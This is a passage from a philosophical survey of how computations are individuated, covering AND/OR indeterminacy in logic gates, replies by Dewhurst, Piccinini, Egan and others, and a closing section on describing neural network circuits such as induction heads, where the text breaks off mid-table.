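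Shagrir offers a more direct defense of premise 4 in the case of P. Suppose that a high output moves an arm, while medium and low outputs leave it still. Suppose also that medium and high outputs stand for oranges, and low outputs for apples. To explain the arm's movement, we should group medium with low and say that P computes AND. To explain how the system sorts fruit, we should group medium with high and say that P computes OR. Shagrir argues that if the explanation of the sorting is computational, then content has determined which computation is relevant. Denying that it is computational would conflict with cognitive science, which offers computational explanations of tasks like detecting the edges of objects. He also doubts that movement can always settle which function P computes without appeal to content. If a medium output moved the arm a little, we would have to decide whether to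 group small movements with large ones or with none, and the same problem would arise.

The fruit example shows that content can help decide which of P's two functions we cite, but it is less clear that content makes P compute that function. P implements both AND and OR throughout, and we could say that it computes both, with each function explaining something different. Content would then identify what we want to explain, as Miłkowski suggests for the rat hippocampus, without being part of the computation that explains it. Shagrir needs the stronger claim that whatever selects a function for an explanation also determines the system's computational identity.

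The arm also raises a difficulty for Shagrir's own standard. In his book he says that what matters is whether states have the same or different contents. This standard can decide how to group P's medium voltages. But low and high have different contents in both wirings of the arm, so the standard does not distinguish AND from OR. To do that, we also need to know which voltage stands for pressure. The case for content is therefore clearer when the grouping of voltages is indeterminate than when the labels are simply exchanged, which is the case that began the debate.

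If content does select the computation, it may also have a causal role, even though computers respond only to the physical form of their symbols. *From computational indeterminacy to the causal relevance of mental content* (2026) argues that content can have this role because one physical state can realize several formal structures.

Even if premise 4 is true, the master argument does not apply directly to systems that have no content. If the voltages of a three-range device stand for nothing, we cannot use the argument to determine which function the device computes. Shagrir denies that it computes any, but he bases this on the standard argument about laptops and stomachs.

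## Replies that fix the computation without meaning

Shagrir's master argument starts from the premise that something outside the gate determines what it computes, and concludes that content does. Defenders of non-semantic accounts can resist in two ways. They can say that the gate's computation is more basic than AND or OR, which leaves nothing for outside factors to determine. Or they can accept the premise but argue that the outside factor is the neighboring parts, the system's evolutionary history or the purposes of whoever is explaining it.

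### A computation more basic than AND or OR

Dewhurst accepts that nothing physical makes gate G an AND gate rather than an OR gate, but denies that this matters for identifying what G computes. G's mirror image gives an upper-range output unless both inputs are in the lower range. Without labels we can't say which of the two is the AND gate, but we can tell them apart. If we put both in the same circuit and send them one lower-range and one upper-range input, G gives a lower-range output and the other gate gives an upper-range output. On Dewhurst's view, a table of voltages is therefore enough to say what each gate computes. Truth and falsity are contents, so whether to call G an AND gate is a further question, which arises only after we have identified the computation.

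Dewhurst treats Shagrir's three-range device P in the same way. Its computation is the whole pattern over low, medium and high voltages, and the AND and OR readings each ignore a difference that the device responds to. He therefore rejects the second premise of the master argument. Shagrir says that a half-adder made from P and Q performs the same computation as an ordinary half-adder when people use both to add. Dewhurst replies that they share only an algorithm and perform different computations, because one mechanism has three types of digit and the other has two.

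This view faces a serious problem. Dewhurst admits that no two physical devices are exactly alike, and that it is unclear which differences between them matter for computation. He considers leaving the choice to experts, as we do when cardiologists decide which features make two people's blood vessels the same kind of system. He also considers accepting that no two devices ever perform the same computation, although he sees that critics may take this as a refutation of the view.

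Copeland, Fresco and Shagrir raised this problem in discussion with Coelho Mollo, who illustrates it with two gates. In each gate, an input that falls in the gap between the voltage ranges produces no proper output.

| | Lower range | Gap | Upper range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate D1 | 0–4 V | 4–5 V | 5–10 V |
| Gate D2 | 0–5 V | 5–6 V | 6–10 V |

An input of 5.5 volts is an upper-range digit for D1 but not a digit for D2. If we individuate computations by voltages, the two gates compute different things, although both give an upper-range output only when both inputs are in the upper range. Coelho Mollo agrees with Dewhurst that computation is more basic than logic, but thinks volts are the wrong level of description. He describes each gate by the classes of input it responds to uniformly. D1 and D2 both have two such classes and the same pattern of responses, so they perform the same computation.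 A hydraulic device that responded to water levels in the same pattern would perform it too. Fresco and Miłkowski (2019), in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, also think Dewhurst gave up computational equivalence too quickly, and argue that mechanists can preserve it even between electrical and hydraulic systems.

Coelho Mollo still has to say which differences in response count, since any two devices will differ somehow if described in enough detail. He answers that only differences relevant to the system's capacity to compute count, and that the system's teleological function determines what that capacity is. But he also holds that a two-range and a three-range device are never computationally equivalent, even if the larger system never uses the third range. It is hard to see why an unused range should count as relevant when other unused differences do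 not. If he counted only the differences that the larger system uses, P would compute one function in a system that ignores the difference between medium and low, and another in a system that ignores the difference between medium and high. That would bring back the dependence on context that the proposal was meant to remove.

### Do the two digits become one?

In *Computational Individuation*, Doherty objects that if only structure individuates computational states, then the digits 0 and 1 are the same digit, and binary computation is impossible. She distinguishes physical states (such as 0 and 5 volts) from digits (the computationally relevant aspects of those states) and from truth values.

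1. If the digits of a gate were determinate, its logical function would be too. Since the logical function is indeterminate, the digits must be.
2. If the digits are indeterminate, we can exchange them without changing the structure of the system. Digits with the same place in a structure are identical if structure is all there is to them.

The second step rests on a mathematical proof. An automorphism is a way of rearranging the elements of a structure that leaves the structure as it was. Let f exchange the digits, so that f(x) = NOT x. Then, by De Morgan's laws,

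f(x AND y) = f(x) OR f(y), and f(x OR y) = f(x) AND f(y).

If we swap 0 and 1 throughout a system that contains NOT, AND and OR, and also swap AND and OR, the pattern stays the same.

The proof depends on exchanging the gates as well as the digits, and we can't do that if G is the only gate. When G's two inputs differ, its output is always in the lower range, so the two digits have different roles in the structure. If we exchange the digits but keep the gate, we get the table of G's mirror image. The objection does apply to a NOT gate on its own, and to any circuit in which every gate has a suitably placed mirror image. But a NOT gate computes the same mathematical function under both labelings. So a single gate's function is indeterminate only if its two digits have different structural roles.

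Doherty applies a similar argument to Coelho Mollo's classes, claiming that exchanging D1's two classes leaves their functional profiles unchanged. This is false if the gate stays the same, for the same reason as with G. She is right, however, that the classes would be interchangeable in a fully symmetrical circuit, and such circuits are possible. She also points out that an account has fewer ways to tell the digits apart if it doesn't tie them to a particular medium. Dewhurst can always distinguish them, because one is 0 volts and the other is 5, but this ties them to a medium.

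Doherty and Dewhurst later developed a reply to Doherty's objection. It draws on the mathematician David Hilbert's view that what matters in a mathematical theory is the structure its axioms define. For example, the complex numbers i and −i both give −1 when squared, and we can swap them throughout the complex numbers without changing any sum or product. Mathematicians still count them as two numbers, because the theory requires two. In the same way, a model of binary computation requires two digits, so a physical system with only one type of state would not implement it. The structuralist can therefore hold that the digits are distinct even where we cannot tell from the structure which is which.

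This reply rejects the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that things with all the same properties are one thing. Rejecting it is defensible, since some philosophers had other reasons to doubt it. Max Black, for example, described a universe that contains only two exactly similar spheres. But the reply also counts any physical structure that matches an abstract one as implementing it, so we need a further condition to exclude rocks and walls. Anderson and Piccinini's conditions might serve.

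Doherty and Dewhurst ask who would be worse off if logical functions stayed indeterminate. An engineer building a computer can stipulate which voltage counts as true, as long as she does so consistently. An engineer trying to find out how an unfamiliar device works can discover its pattern of responses. If the structuralist is right, she then knows everything about its computation, and the choice between AND and OR is a matter of labeling. A defender of the semantic view will reply that whether the structuralist is right is the point in dispute.

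Klein claims that the issue in such cases is isomorphism, not indeterminacy. Two structures are isomorphic if we can match their elements one to one in a way that preserves all the relations among them. AND and OR are isomorphic because they are duals. On this view, G does one thing, which we can describe in two equivalent ways, much as we can give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Shagrir lists Klein with Dewhurst, Coelho Mollo, Piccinini and Anderson among those who leave the interpretation of a system's states out of computational theories.

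Isomorphism is a good diagnosis of G but not of P. For instance, no swapping of 0 and 1 turns XOR into OR, yet Shagrir's device Q implements one or the other depending on how we group its medium voltages. So anyone who adopts Klein's view must also either follow Dewhurst and identify a three-range device's computation with its full three-range pattern, or find something else that selects a grouping.

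### Neighboring parts and wide functions

Piccinini concedes that Shagrir's device implements more than one computation, but holds that the device's context determines which one explains its behavior. He calls the relevant functions wide, because we identify them by looking at how a mechanism interacts with its surroundings. For a nervous system, he thinks we need to look only as far as the sensory receptors and muscle fibers.

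This works well for some cases. Suppose P's output wire runs to a switch that closes at high voltage and stays open at medium and low voltages. In this circuit P works as an AND gate, if we label the high range 1. If the switch closed at medium voltages too, P would work as an OR gate. We can find out which kind of switch it is by measuring it, without asking what the voltages represent.

However, a circuit's neighboring parts may not determine which computation it performs either. In one version of Shagrir's example, a three-range circuit controls a robotic arm.

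| Output of the circuit | Movement of the arm |
|---|---|
| 1–2 V | none, or at most 45 degrees |
| 3–4 V | 45 to 90 degrees |
| 5–6 V | more than 90 degrees |

The circuit computes OR if we count anything above 45 degrees as movement, and AND if we count only angles above 90 degrees. The voltages and movements are the same in both cases, so a scientist who observed every input and movement could not tell which description was correct. Extending the system to include the arm replaces the question of how to group voltages with the question of how to group angles.

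Piccinini answers that we should normally attribute to a system its "maximal task", the one that uses all the inputs and outputs it can distinguish. The circuit then computes the three-valued function. He adds that it would be wasteful to build a device with three ranges and use only two. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf reply that engineers build devices that often do less than they can. The arithmetic unit of a processor, for example, has more inputs than any one of its operations needs, because some inputs select the operation. Natural selection does not guarantee optimal design either. Their examples show that maximal use is a rule of thumb, although a fairly good one for a circuit that is not connected to anything else.

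Labels raise the same problem. Suppose gate S is wired so that a high input stands for pressure on the arm's grasping surface and a high output makes the arm move. The arm then moves when there is pressure on at least one side. If we label pressure and movement 1, the sensors, gate and arm together compute OR. But if we label *no* pressure and *no* movement 1, they compute AND, because the arm stays still only when there is no pressure on either side. Coelho Mollo similarly objects that a system can be fully dual, with two consistent interpretations of every gate and of the system as a whole. The context that was supposed to settle one gate's function is then equally indeterminate. He thinks such systems are improbable but possible.

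Piccinini can avoid the problem of labels by combining wide functions with his claim that exchanging labels only changes the notation. The neighbors then have to determine only how the states of devices such as P are grouped, since nothing about G or S is left to settle. This is the most defensible version of his reply, but he still has to account for cases such as the robotic arm.

### The plankton that seeks food and avoids crowds

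Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2025) suggest that when the parts neighboring a system do not determine what it computes, we should look at what the system does for the organism in its environment. Their example is a hypothetical plankton, similar to an arrow worm, with two light receptors that each distinguish no light, dim light and bright light. It drifts when neither receptor detects light, swims upward when both detect bright light, and swims sideways in the other seven cases. This is the same pattern as P's, with light in place of input voltages and movements in place of output voltages.

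Suppose some of the animal's ancestors survived because the system helped them find food near the surface, and it also helped them escape rivals when many of their own kind were nearby. The two benefits suggest different ways of grouping the states.

| Benefit to the animal | Grouping of light | Grouping of movements | Mathematical function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding food near the surface | none and dim together, bright apart | drifting and sideways together, upward apart | AND |
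| Moving away from competitors | none apart, dim and bright together | drifting apart, sideways and upward together | OR |

Only upward movement takes the animal to the food, but any active movement takes it away from its competitors. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf conclude that the system computes AND when its purpose is to reach food and OR when its purpose is to get away from competitors. Piccinini's wide functions cannot distinguish the two computations, because they extend only as far as the receptors and the fins, which do the same thing in both cases.

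They look first at what happens inside the system, and go outside it only if that does not settle which computation the system performs. Outside the system, they consider nearby effects before distant ones. A heart's effects, from nearest to most distant, include contracting, pumping blood and delivering oxygen. This order answers the complaint that they appeal to the environment only when it suits them, but it requires a theory on which distant effects can be teleological functions. The philosopher Justin Garson holds that only a part's most immediate effect is its function. They reply that biologists routinely say the pancreas has the function of regulating blood sugar, not merely of secreting insulin.

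They also accept that the search can stop early. Suppose the animal contains a part that evolved to respond only to the signal for upward movement. The animal then uses the system as an AND gate, and we need not consider the sea. If another part responds to the signals for both upward and sideways movement, the animal also uses the system as an OR gate. With both parts at work, the system is two gates at once, and no indeterminacy remains.

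Some consequences of this view are hard to accept. If half of the population moved to a new region, where the part that used the AND signal still benefited the animal but no longer used that signal, the system would stop computing, although its structure would be unchanged. If a duplicate of the second part appeared by chance in an animal that never evolved one, the animal would be physically identical to one that evolved both parts, but its system would have only the function of computing AND. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf accept both results, adding that the system may acquire the second function if the new part goes on benefiting the animal. The chance duplicate raises the same worry as the half-adder that a storm put together in a scrapyard. This view makes computing depend on history, though at least not on anyone's interpretation.

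The example also probably doesn't achieve everything it is meant to. The animal's system always follows the same three-way pattern. When the animal searches for food, drifting and swimming sideways have different uses, because it explores by swimming sideways. So one could say that the system computes a three-valued function throughout, and that AND and OR describe the parts of this pattern that explain feeding and dispersal. Critics can make this reply to Shagrir's fruit sorter, and a defender of the semantic view can use it here against teleological functions.

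The example also settles only how to group the states. After grouping no light with dim light, we can still label bright light 0, which turns AND into OR. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf set this kind of indeterminacy aside because Piccinini does not regard it as a problem.

### Is this content under another name?

The most serious objection to the plankton proposal is that it reintroduces meaning. According to teleosemantics, a popular family of theories about mental content, a state represents something partly because of its teleological function. If a signal benefited the animal's ancestors because it guided them to food, one might say that the signal represents food and that the proposal is therefore a version of the semantic view.

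Fresco, Artiga and Wolf give two answers. First, they argue that a teleological function is not enough for representation. Hearts, wings and legs have functions but do not represent anything, so most teleosemantic theories add a further condition. Kim Sterelny requires that a system track the same distant thing through different cues. Peter Schulte requires constancy mechanisms, which keep a response steady while the stimulation changes. Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea require, among other things, a sender and a receiver of signals. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf's proposal includes no such condition. Second, they argue that a defender of the semantic view could accept the proposal but would lose one of the main reasons for holding that view, because if teleological functions are enough to resolve the indeterminacy, the indeterminacy no longer shows that computation needs content.

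The strength of the first answer depends on the theory of content. The plankton responds directly to the light that reaches it, without using several cues or a constancy mechanism, so on Sterelny's or Schulte's theory its states probably represent nothing. Their function still selects a grouping. On a theory that emphasizes senders and receivers, the version with an internal part that uses the signal comes close to representing. Content and function are both present in that version, so it can't show which of them selects the grouping. But the charge is that function *is* content, and one case of function without content is enough to answer it.

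### Computation relative to a labeling scheme

The replies so far look for a fact that singles out one computation. Curtis-Trudel (2022), in *The ~In~Determinacy of Computation*, argues that we do not need one. The problem he addresses is that computational explanation seems to require a system to have a single computational description at a time, but most systems that have one seem to have many. If nothing favors one of them, many computational explanations would fail. He proposes that a system has a computational identity only relative to a labeling scheme, which is a way of regarding the system computationally that is set by the context. The same system may perform different computations under different schemes, but it performs exactly one under each.

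Each way of grouping P's medium voltages is such a scheme, so P computes AND relative to one and OR relative to the other. These statements are compatible, just as a passenger can be at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform. Someone who uses the first scheme to explain an arm's movement and the second to explain the sorting of fruit has given two determinate explanations.

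This proposal agrees with much of Shagrir's argument. Curtis-Trudel accepts that a system can implement several computations at once and that context affects which of them counts. They disagree about what context contributes. On the semantic view, as Curtis-Trudel (2019) describes it in the slides of a talk, states with the same or similar contents go into the same group, so content would supply the scheme. But an engineer's intentions, a neighboring switch or an animal's need for food could also supply one. The proposal therefore shows that explanations can succeed without a computational identity that holds in every context, but it does not by itself explain what makes one scheme the right one in a given context.

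That omission matters more for brains than for laptops, where we can say that the designers and users choose the scheme. If the scheme for a brain depends on the scientist who studies it, so does what the brain computes. Curtis-Trudel may be content with this, since he compares computing to counting cards. Someone who wants computation to explain the mind will probably want the scheme to come from the brain itself, and would then have to choose teleological functions, causal relations or content as its basis.

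### Lee's pluralism

The philosopher Jonny Lee proposed in 2018 that we should be pluralists about computation, with a place for mechanisms, wide functions and content. A pluralist need not decide which of these *always* individuates computations. An engineer looking for a replacement part cares about voltages, so for her G and its mirror image are different. Someone studying the grasping arm cares about what sets gate S off and what S makes the arm do. The two societies that use Rescorla's divisor machines care about what the numerals mean.

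Curtis-Trudel's relativism uses one notion of computational identity, which is relative to a scheme. Pluralism allows several notions, so there may be more than one correct answer to whether two devices perform the same computation, even when everyone agrees about the devices. For example, the half-adder made from P and Q performs the same computation as an ordinary half-adder by one standard and a different computation by another.

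Pluralism gives up the general claim on each side. If content individuates some computations, Piccinini is wrong that it never does, and if voltages or wide functions individuate others, the semantic view is wrong that content always helps. A strict mechanist can reply that the supposed plurality is a matter of emphasis, since any system that performs a meaningful computation also performs a more basic one without meaning. Rescorla considered this reply and asked why the more basic description should have priority. Pluralism appeals mainly to those who see no good answer to his question, as it lets scientists choose the description that explains the most in each case.

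### What the semantic view still has to show

Shagrir is right that nothing inside P favors AND over OR. But a switch, an evolutionary history or a scientist's purpose can, and none of these has to involve content. To complete the argument, a defender of the semantic view needs a case in which a difference in content changes the computation while the causes and teleological functions stay the same.

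Rescorla's two divisor machines are physically identical, but it is natural to say that only one of them computes greatest common divisors. A defender of teleological functions can reply that the machines have different functions, because one is for finding the common divisors of numbers written in base 10 and the other for numbers written in base 13. But this description mentions what the numerals stand for. It is difficult to state the purpose of such a machine without mentioning meaning, whereas the plankton's need to reach its food can be stated without it. The case for content is therefore strongest when a device's teleological function is to give the right answer about something. This is awkward for Rescorla, who believes that descriptions without content may have priority for artificial computers and that content matters most in the mind.

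Functions and contents are harder to separate in the mind. A visual state that tracks the size of an object at different distances may satisfy even Schulte's condition for representation. If the teleosemantic theories are right, its content consists partly in its function, so the two will select the same grouping. We could not then find a case in which one varies without the other, and defenders of the semantic view would need some other reason to say that the state selects a computation because of what it represents. The same question arises for the argument of *From computational indeterminacy to the causal relevance of mental content*, since a teleological function that selects among a state's formal structures could make the same causal difference as content.

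## Mathematical content as a middle position

In Shagrir's arm example, the voltages stand both for truth values, which make the gate an OR gate or an AND gate, and for pressure on the arm. The philosopher Frances Egan holds that a computational theory maps a system's states to mathematical objects, such as numbers or truth values, and that this mathematical content belongs to the theory. She regards content about the world, such as pressure or fruit, as only a gloss, an informal description that helps people connect the theory with what they wanted to explain. Egan has worked on this position since the 1990s, most recently in the book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). Maley (2023) describes her view as a partial separation of computation from representation, less radical than the one Piccinini and Bahar propose.

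### The realization function and the interpretation function

Egan (2020), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, explains the view with a device that adds. Two mappings connect the device with arithmetic:

- The *realization function* groups the device's physical states into vehicles. It might, for example, map a range of voltages to the numeral "2".
- The *interpretation function* maps vehicles to mathematical objects, such as the numeral "2" to the number 2.

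The device computes addition if, for any two numbers, being in the states that map to them causes it to go into the state that maps to their sum.

Egan is a realist about vehicles and compares them with genes. Biologists group chemical structures by their power to produce certain proteins and ignore many of their other chemical properties, but this doesn't make genes any less real. She is not a realist about content in the same way, because vehicles would have the same causal roles even if nobody interpreted them.

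### A visual filter

One of Egan's main examples is a filter that processes the retinal image at an early stage in the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan identifies the filter computationally by the mathematical function it computes, the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The Gaussian part replaces the value at each point with a weighted average of the values around it, which smooths out noise. The Laplacian part then compares each point with its neighbors. Its output is zero where the light is constant, positive on the dark side of a boundary and negative on the bright side.

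A simplified version with one row of six points shows how this works. To smooth the row, we add half of each point's value to a quarter of each neighbor's. To get the output, we add the two neighbors' smoothed values and subtract twice the point's own. We assume the light stays the same beyond both ends of the row.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
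| Smoothed | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Output | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The output changes sign between points 3 and 4, where the light jumps. Marr called such a place a zero-crossing, and his theory uses zero-crossings to find edges.

Egan's account separates three layers in this case.

| Layer | In Marr's filter | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Types of neural activity | The realization function |
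| Mathematical content | Numbers, such as 10 and 50 in, 10 and −10 out | The interpretation function |
| Gloss | Light intensities in, sharp changes in intensity out, and edges at a later stage | The theorist's explanatory purposes |

The numbers alone do not explain why the filter helps an animal see, so Egan adds an ecological component, which consists of general facts about the animal's surroundings. In our world, sharp changes in light that show up at several scales in the same place usually come from physical boundaries. Together with the mathematics, this fact explains how the filter contributes to sight, without our having to claim that anything in the brain represents an edge. The filter would compute the same mathematical function in an auditory system, or in a world where light behaved differently, but there it might not help anyone see.

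*Author's Reply to Frances Egan* objects to Egan's realism about vehicles on the grounds that the Laplacian, which describes them, is an idealization that assumes infinite precision and ignores random variation. But a logic gate also matches its truth table only within a tolerance, and we do not usually conclude that high and low voltages are unreal. The objection shows that the filter computes the mathematical function approximately.

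### Why Egan calls worldly content a gloss

Egan argues that our explanatory interests help decide which worldly content we assign. She imagines a visual mechanism, Visua, whose states vary with the edges of nearby objects. A physical duplicate, Twin Visua, belongs to an animal on another planet, where light behaves differently and the same states vary with shadows. Tracking shadows helps that animal see. A textbook author on Earth would say that the mechanism represents edges. If an editor wanted one edition for both planets, the author could say that it represents "edgedows", a property that covers both. But readers on each planet would then need an appendix to translate this back into terms they care about. The assigned content changes with the audience for the explanation, while the mechanism stays the same.

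Egan's example is the state that makes a frog snap at a passing fly. This state correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things. A theorist who studies the frog's place in its ecosystem will probably say that the state represents a fly, while one who studies how the frog's eyes work may prefer "small dark moving thing". Egan thinks no natural relation between the state and the world favors one of these contents over the others.

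A gloss can still be useful because it lets us say, for instance, that an animal has mistaken a shadow for an edge, even though the filter computed the same mathematical function as always. For Egan, this is a mistake only relative to the task of seeing.

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, finds the argument unpersuasive because, even if we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it does not follow that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends entirely on our interests. Orlandi also questions whether a visual filter and an auditory filter are in the same kinds of state just because they compute the same function. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tire gauge, and it may matter which one it is. This seems right about the instrument's purpose, but Egan and proponents of the semantic view disagree about whether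 it matters for what the instrument computes.

### Whether mathematical content is representation

Egan's earlier papers give mathematical content a strong role. In 2014 she wrote that saying a mechanism computes a mathematical function just means treating its inputs as representing the function's arguments and its outputs as representing the values. On this view, computation involves representation by definition. But she admitted that none of the usual theories of content explains how a brain state could represent a number. For example, a state can't come to represent 50 by being caused by 50, because numbers don't cause anything.

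Egan's recent statements are more relaxed. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she writes that there is "little point in asking" whether structures in the motor system really represent vectors. According to Orlandi, the book compares the mapping from states to numbers with measurement. When we say that an object has a mass of seven grams, we use a number to pick out a physical property, but the mass has no special relation to the number seven, since we would use a different number in other units.

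Orlandi asks whether anything of this kind should be called "content". The measurement analogy gives a good reason to think it should not. We use the number seven to represent the mass of a seven-gram object, but the object doesn't represent the number. If the analogy holds, the theorist's numbers represent the states of Marr's filter, and those states need not represent anything. In that case, Egan's position is closer to Piccinini's than the word "content" suggests.

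### Facchin's criticism

Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents* (2024), argues that mathematical content fails the standards Egan uses to reject other theories of content. Egan objects that those theories cannot assign one determinate content to a state. Facchin replies that the interpretation function can't either. If a device adds numbers from 1 to 9, we could also map its vehicles to American presidents in order of office, so that the run that gives 7 + 9 = 16 takes Jackson and Harrison to Lincoln.

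Egan could answer that presidents are not mathematical objects, but this does not help with logic gates, where both interpretations use truth values. Facchin adds two points to the familiar choice between AND and OR:

- Even when the mathematical function is settled, the contents may not be. Knowing that a gate computes NOT, for example, does not tell us which digit stands for true.
- Putting a gate in a larger circuit does not remove the problem. If we feed the output of an AND gate into a NOT gate, the pair computes NAND ("not both"). If we exchange true and false everywhere, the same pair computes NOR ("neither").

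Facchin also argues that Egan's definition of computation is circular. Under this definition, a device computes a function because its states represent the function's arguments and values. But if the states represent these things only because a suitable mapping exists, we have to identify the vehicles and their computational organization before we can interpret them, so representation also depends on computation.

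Both criticisms are serious if mathematical content is something that a system has, but much less serious if the mapping is like measurement. An object's mass is not indeterminate just because we can give it in grams or in ounces. The circularity also disappears, because the causal organization comes first and the numbers describe it. But Egan then has to give up the claim that computing requires representing mathematical objects.

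Facchin also argues that mathematical content sometimes fails to explain, as with adversarial examples. These are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, but which a neural network misclassifies with high confidence. Researchers knew the mathematics of these networks completely, but adversarial examples surprised them. The same altered image also tends to fool networks with different weights, so networks with different mathematical contents make the same error. Facchin adds that the proposed explanations use worldly content. According to one of them, networks confuse looking like a tiger with looking like something that *is* a tiger.

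This argument proves less than Facchin claims. Weights are neither the inputs nor the outputs of the function that a network computes, and networks with very different weights can compute nearly the same function. So networks that share an error may also share the relevant mathematical content. Stating the function does not explain why training produced it, but an explanation could cite patterns in the training images, and it isn't obvious that such an explanation requires the network's own states to be about anything.

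### Why Piccinini does without mathematical content

In Egan's terms, Piccinini thinks the realization function is enough to individuate a computation. Facchin's discussion supports this. We must identify vehicles before we can assign numbers to them, and any pattern among the numbers is already a pattern among the vehicles because the interpretation function is one-to-one. In the half-adder, for example, replacing "high" with 1 and "low" with 0 gives us no new predictions.

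Mathematical content helps us classify systems that have little else in common. Suppose your hand is at (2, 1) in your field of view and a cup is at (5, 5). On one theory of motor control that Egan discusses, the brain subtracts the first vector from the second to get (3, 4), the displacement the hand needs. Egan points out that a sailor who knows where the ship and a buried treasure lie relative to the home port can find a course by the same subtraction. The brain's spikes and the sailor's marks on paper are very different vehicles, but by describing both processes mathematically we can see what they have in common and apply anything we know about vector subtraction to both.

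Piccinini can accept this too, since he already allows us to group a binary adder with a decimal one while holding that they perform different computations. On this view, mathematical content is useful for explaining computations but not required for performing them. Sprevak disagrees, arguing in *Computation, individuation, and the received view on representation* (2010) that Egan's arguments do not show that computation is possible without representational content, and that the content it needs may be of any type.

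### Shagrir's challenge

Shagrir challenged Egan in an online symposium about her book in 2026. His argument runs as follows:

1. What the voltages stand for in the world settles whether gate S in the arm computes OR or AND.
2. On Egan's view, content about the world is a gloss.
3. So on her view, what S computes is partly a gloss.

Egan can't easily accept this conclusion, because she holds that computational structures are as real as written texts. She had earlier dismissed contrived interpretations as explaining nothing. Shagrir answers that neither interpretation of S is contrived in this way, because OR explains the arm's movement in one wiring and AND explains it in the other. He adds that Egan can't follow Piccinini and leave interpretation out of computational theories, because mathematical content would then be a gloss too.

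In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan rejects the first premise. She argues that how S reacts to its inputs is an internal fact about S, determined by its causal organization. The external facts that make a difference are causal facts about voltages, not facts about what represents what. We may describe these facts in terms of content, but the description does not explain the movement. She says that how S behaves under different input voltages fully determines its computational description.

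### The same gate with different connections

The reply has to work for a gate that stays the same while its connections change. Suppose something presses only the left side of the arm.

| | Voltages that S receives | Output of S | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure sends a high voltage | left high, right low | high | moves |
| Pressure sends a low voltage | left low, right high | high | stays still |

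In both wirings S receives one high and one low voltage and gives a high output. The arm behaves differently because the sensors send different voltages when pressed and the arm responds to different outputs. Egan describes S as receiving high voltages in one case and low voltages in the other, but S can receive both in either wiring. Its full table of inputs and outputs is also the same in both. So we cannot determine from S's behavior whether to call it an OR gate or an AND gate, and this part of her reply fails.

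The other part is better, because the connections to the sensors and the arm are causal facts that explain the movement in both wirings, and this is enough to resist Shagrir's first premise. But it fits badly with Egan's 2014 claim that Marr's filter computes its function independently even of its *internal* surroundings. If the connections determine what S computes, a gate's computation does depend on its internal surroundings. If they do not, S computes the same thing in both wirings, and "OR" and "AND" describe the larger system of sensors, gate and arm.

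The second option suits Egan better. The two larger systems differ causally, but which one we call OR and which AND still depends on whether we label pressure and movement 1 or 0. That labeling is a convention, which Egan can accept because she already says that mathematical content has a "pragmatic rationale". Shagrir would then be right that the choice between "OR" and "AND" is partly a gloss, but the causal organization both names describe would not be one.

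Devices with three voltage ranges, such as P, cause more trouble for this answer, because their realization function is also in doubt. Egan says this function picks out the causal structure that matters for the capacity we want to explain. If we want to explain two capacities, we may have to group P's medium voltages in two ways, and then our interests help decide what the vehicles are. A reader of her summary on the Brains Blog argued similarly that if explanatory relevance is partly pragmatic, the line between theory and gloss collapses. Egan replied that theorists do describe their target in terms of content, but their explanation need not mention content. This is fair, but it doesn't settle how to group P's voltages. Her best answer is probably Dewhurst's, which counts all three ranges as vehicles whatever we want to explain.

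## Neural network circuits described without meaning

Researchers usually label the circuits they find in trained neural networks with descriptions such as "this unit detects edges" or "this part adds". If computing does not require content, we should be able to remove the labels and still have a description of the computation. Two unusually well-understood circuits make good test cases, one that continues repeated sequences of text and one that does arithmetic.

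### What a circuit claim contains

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide an explanation of this kind into two components. The first is the circuit, a part of the network's graph of units and connections that contains at least one path from an input to an output. The second is a mapping from the activations in the circuit to the variables of a simpler algorithm. In their example, a network recognizes rectangles using some parts that detect edges, others that detect right angles, and a last part that uses AND to confirm that there are four right angles. The mapping must be consistent, meaning that running the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then running the algorithm.

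In the terms of the debate about computing, a circuit claim has three ingredients:

- *Vehicles*: the activations, which are the values that units take for a given input, and the tokens, which are the items from a fixed list that the network takes in and puts out.
- *Operations*: what the weights and the attention mechanism do to the vehicles, such as multiplying activations by weights and adding up the results.
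- *Labels*: the names that researchers give to the vehicles' values. Some labels, such as 0 and 1, only distinguish one value from another. Others, such as "right angle", say what a value stands for.

If we delete "right angle" from the rectangle example, we still have the claim that one part gives one output when four other parts all have a certain value, and a different output otherwise. We can test this by changing those values. Whether we call the operation AND depends on which value we label 0 and which we label 1, since swapping the labels turns AND into OR, as with gate G.

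A description without labels can give activations as numbers without attributing mathematical content to them. In an ordinary computer, an activation of 0.7 is a string of bits, and the processor combines such strings by fixed rules, much as the half-adder combines high and low voltages. On an analog chip, the same activation could be a voltage. In both cases the number identifies the vehicle, as a number of grams identifies a mass.

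Whether a network implements a proposed algorithm is a further question. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) approaches it by comparing the effects of interventions on the network with the effects of interventions on the algorithm.

### An induction head, step by step

Most language models are transformers. A transformer receives a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the sequence. Its attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head compares a query vector with a key vector from each earlier position, then copies information mainly from the positions that match best.

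An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines it by its behavior. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A occurs again, the head raises the score of B. In the best-understood cases, this takes two heads in different layers. Suppose the model has received five tokens, which we identify only by their vocabulary numbers.

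| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
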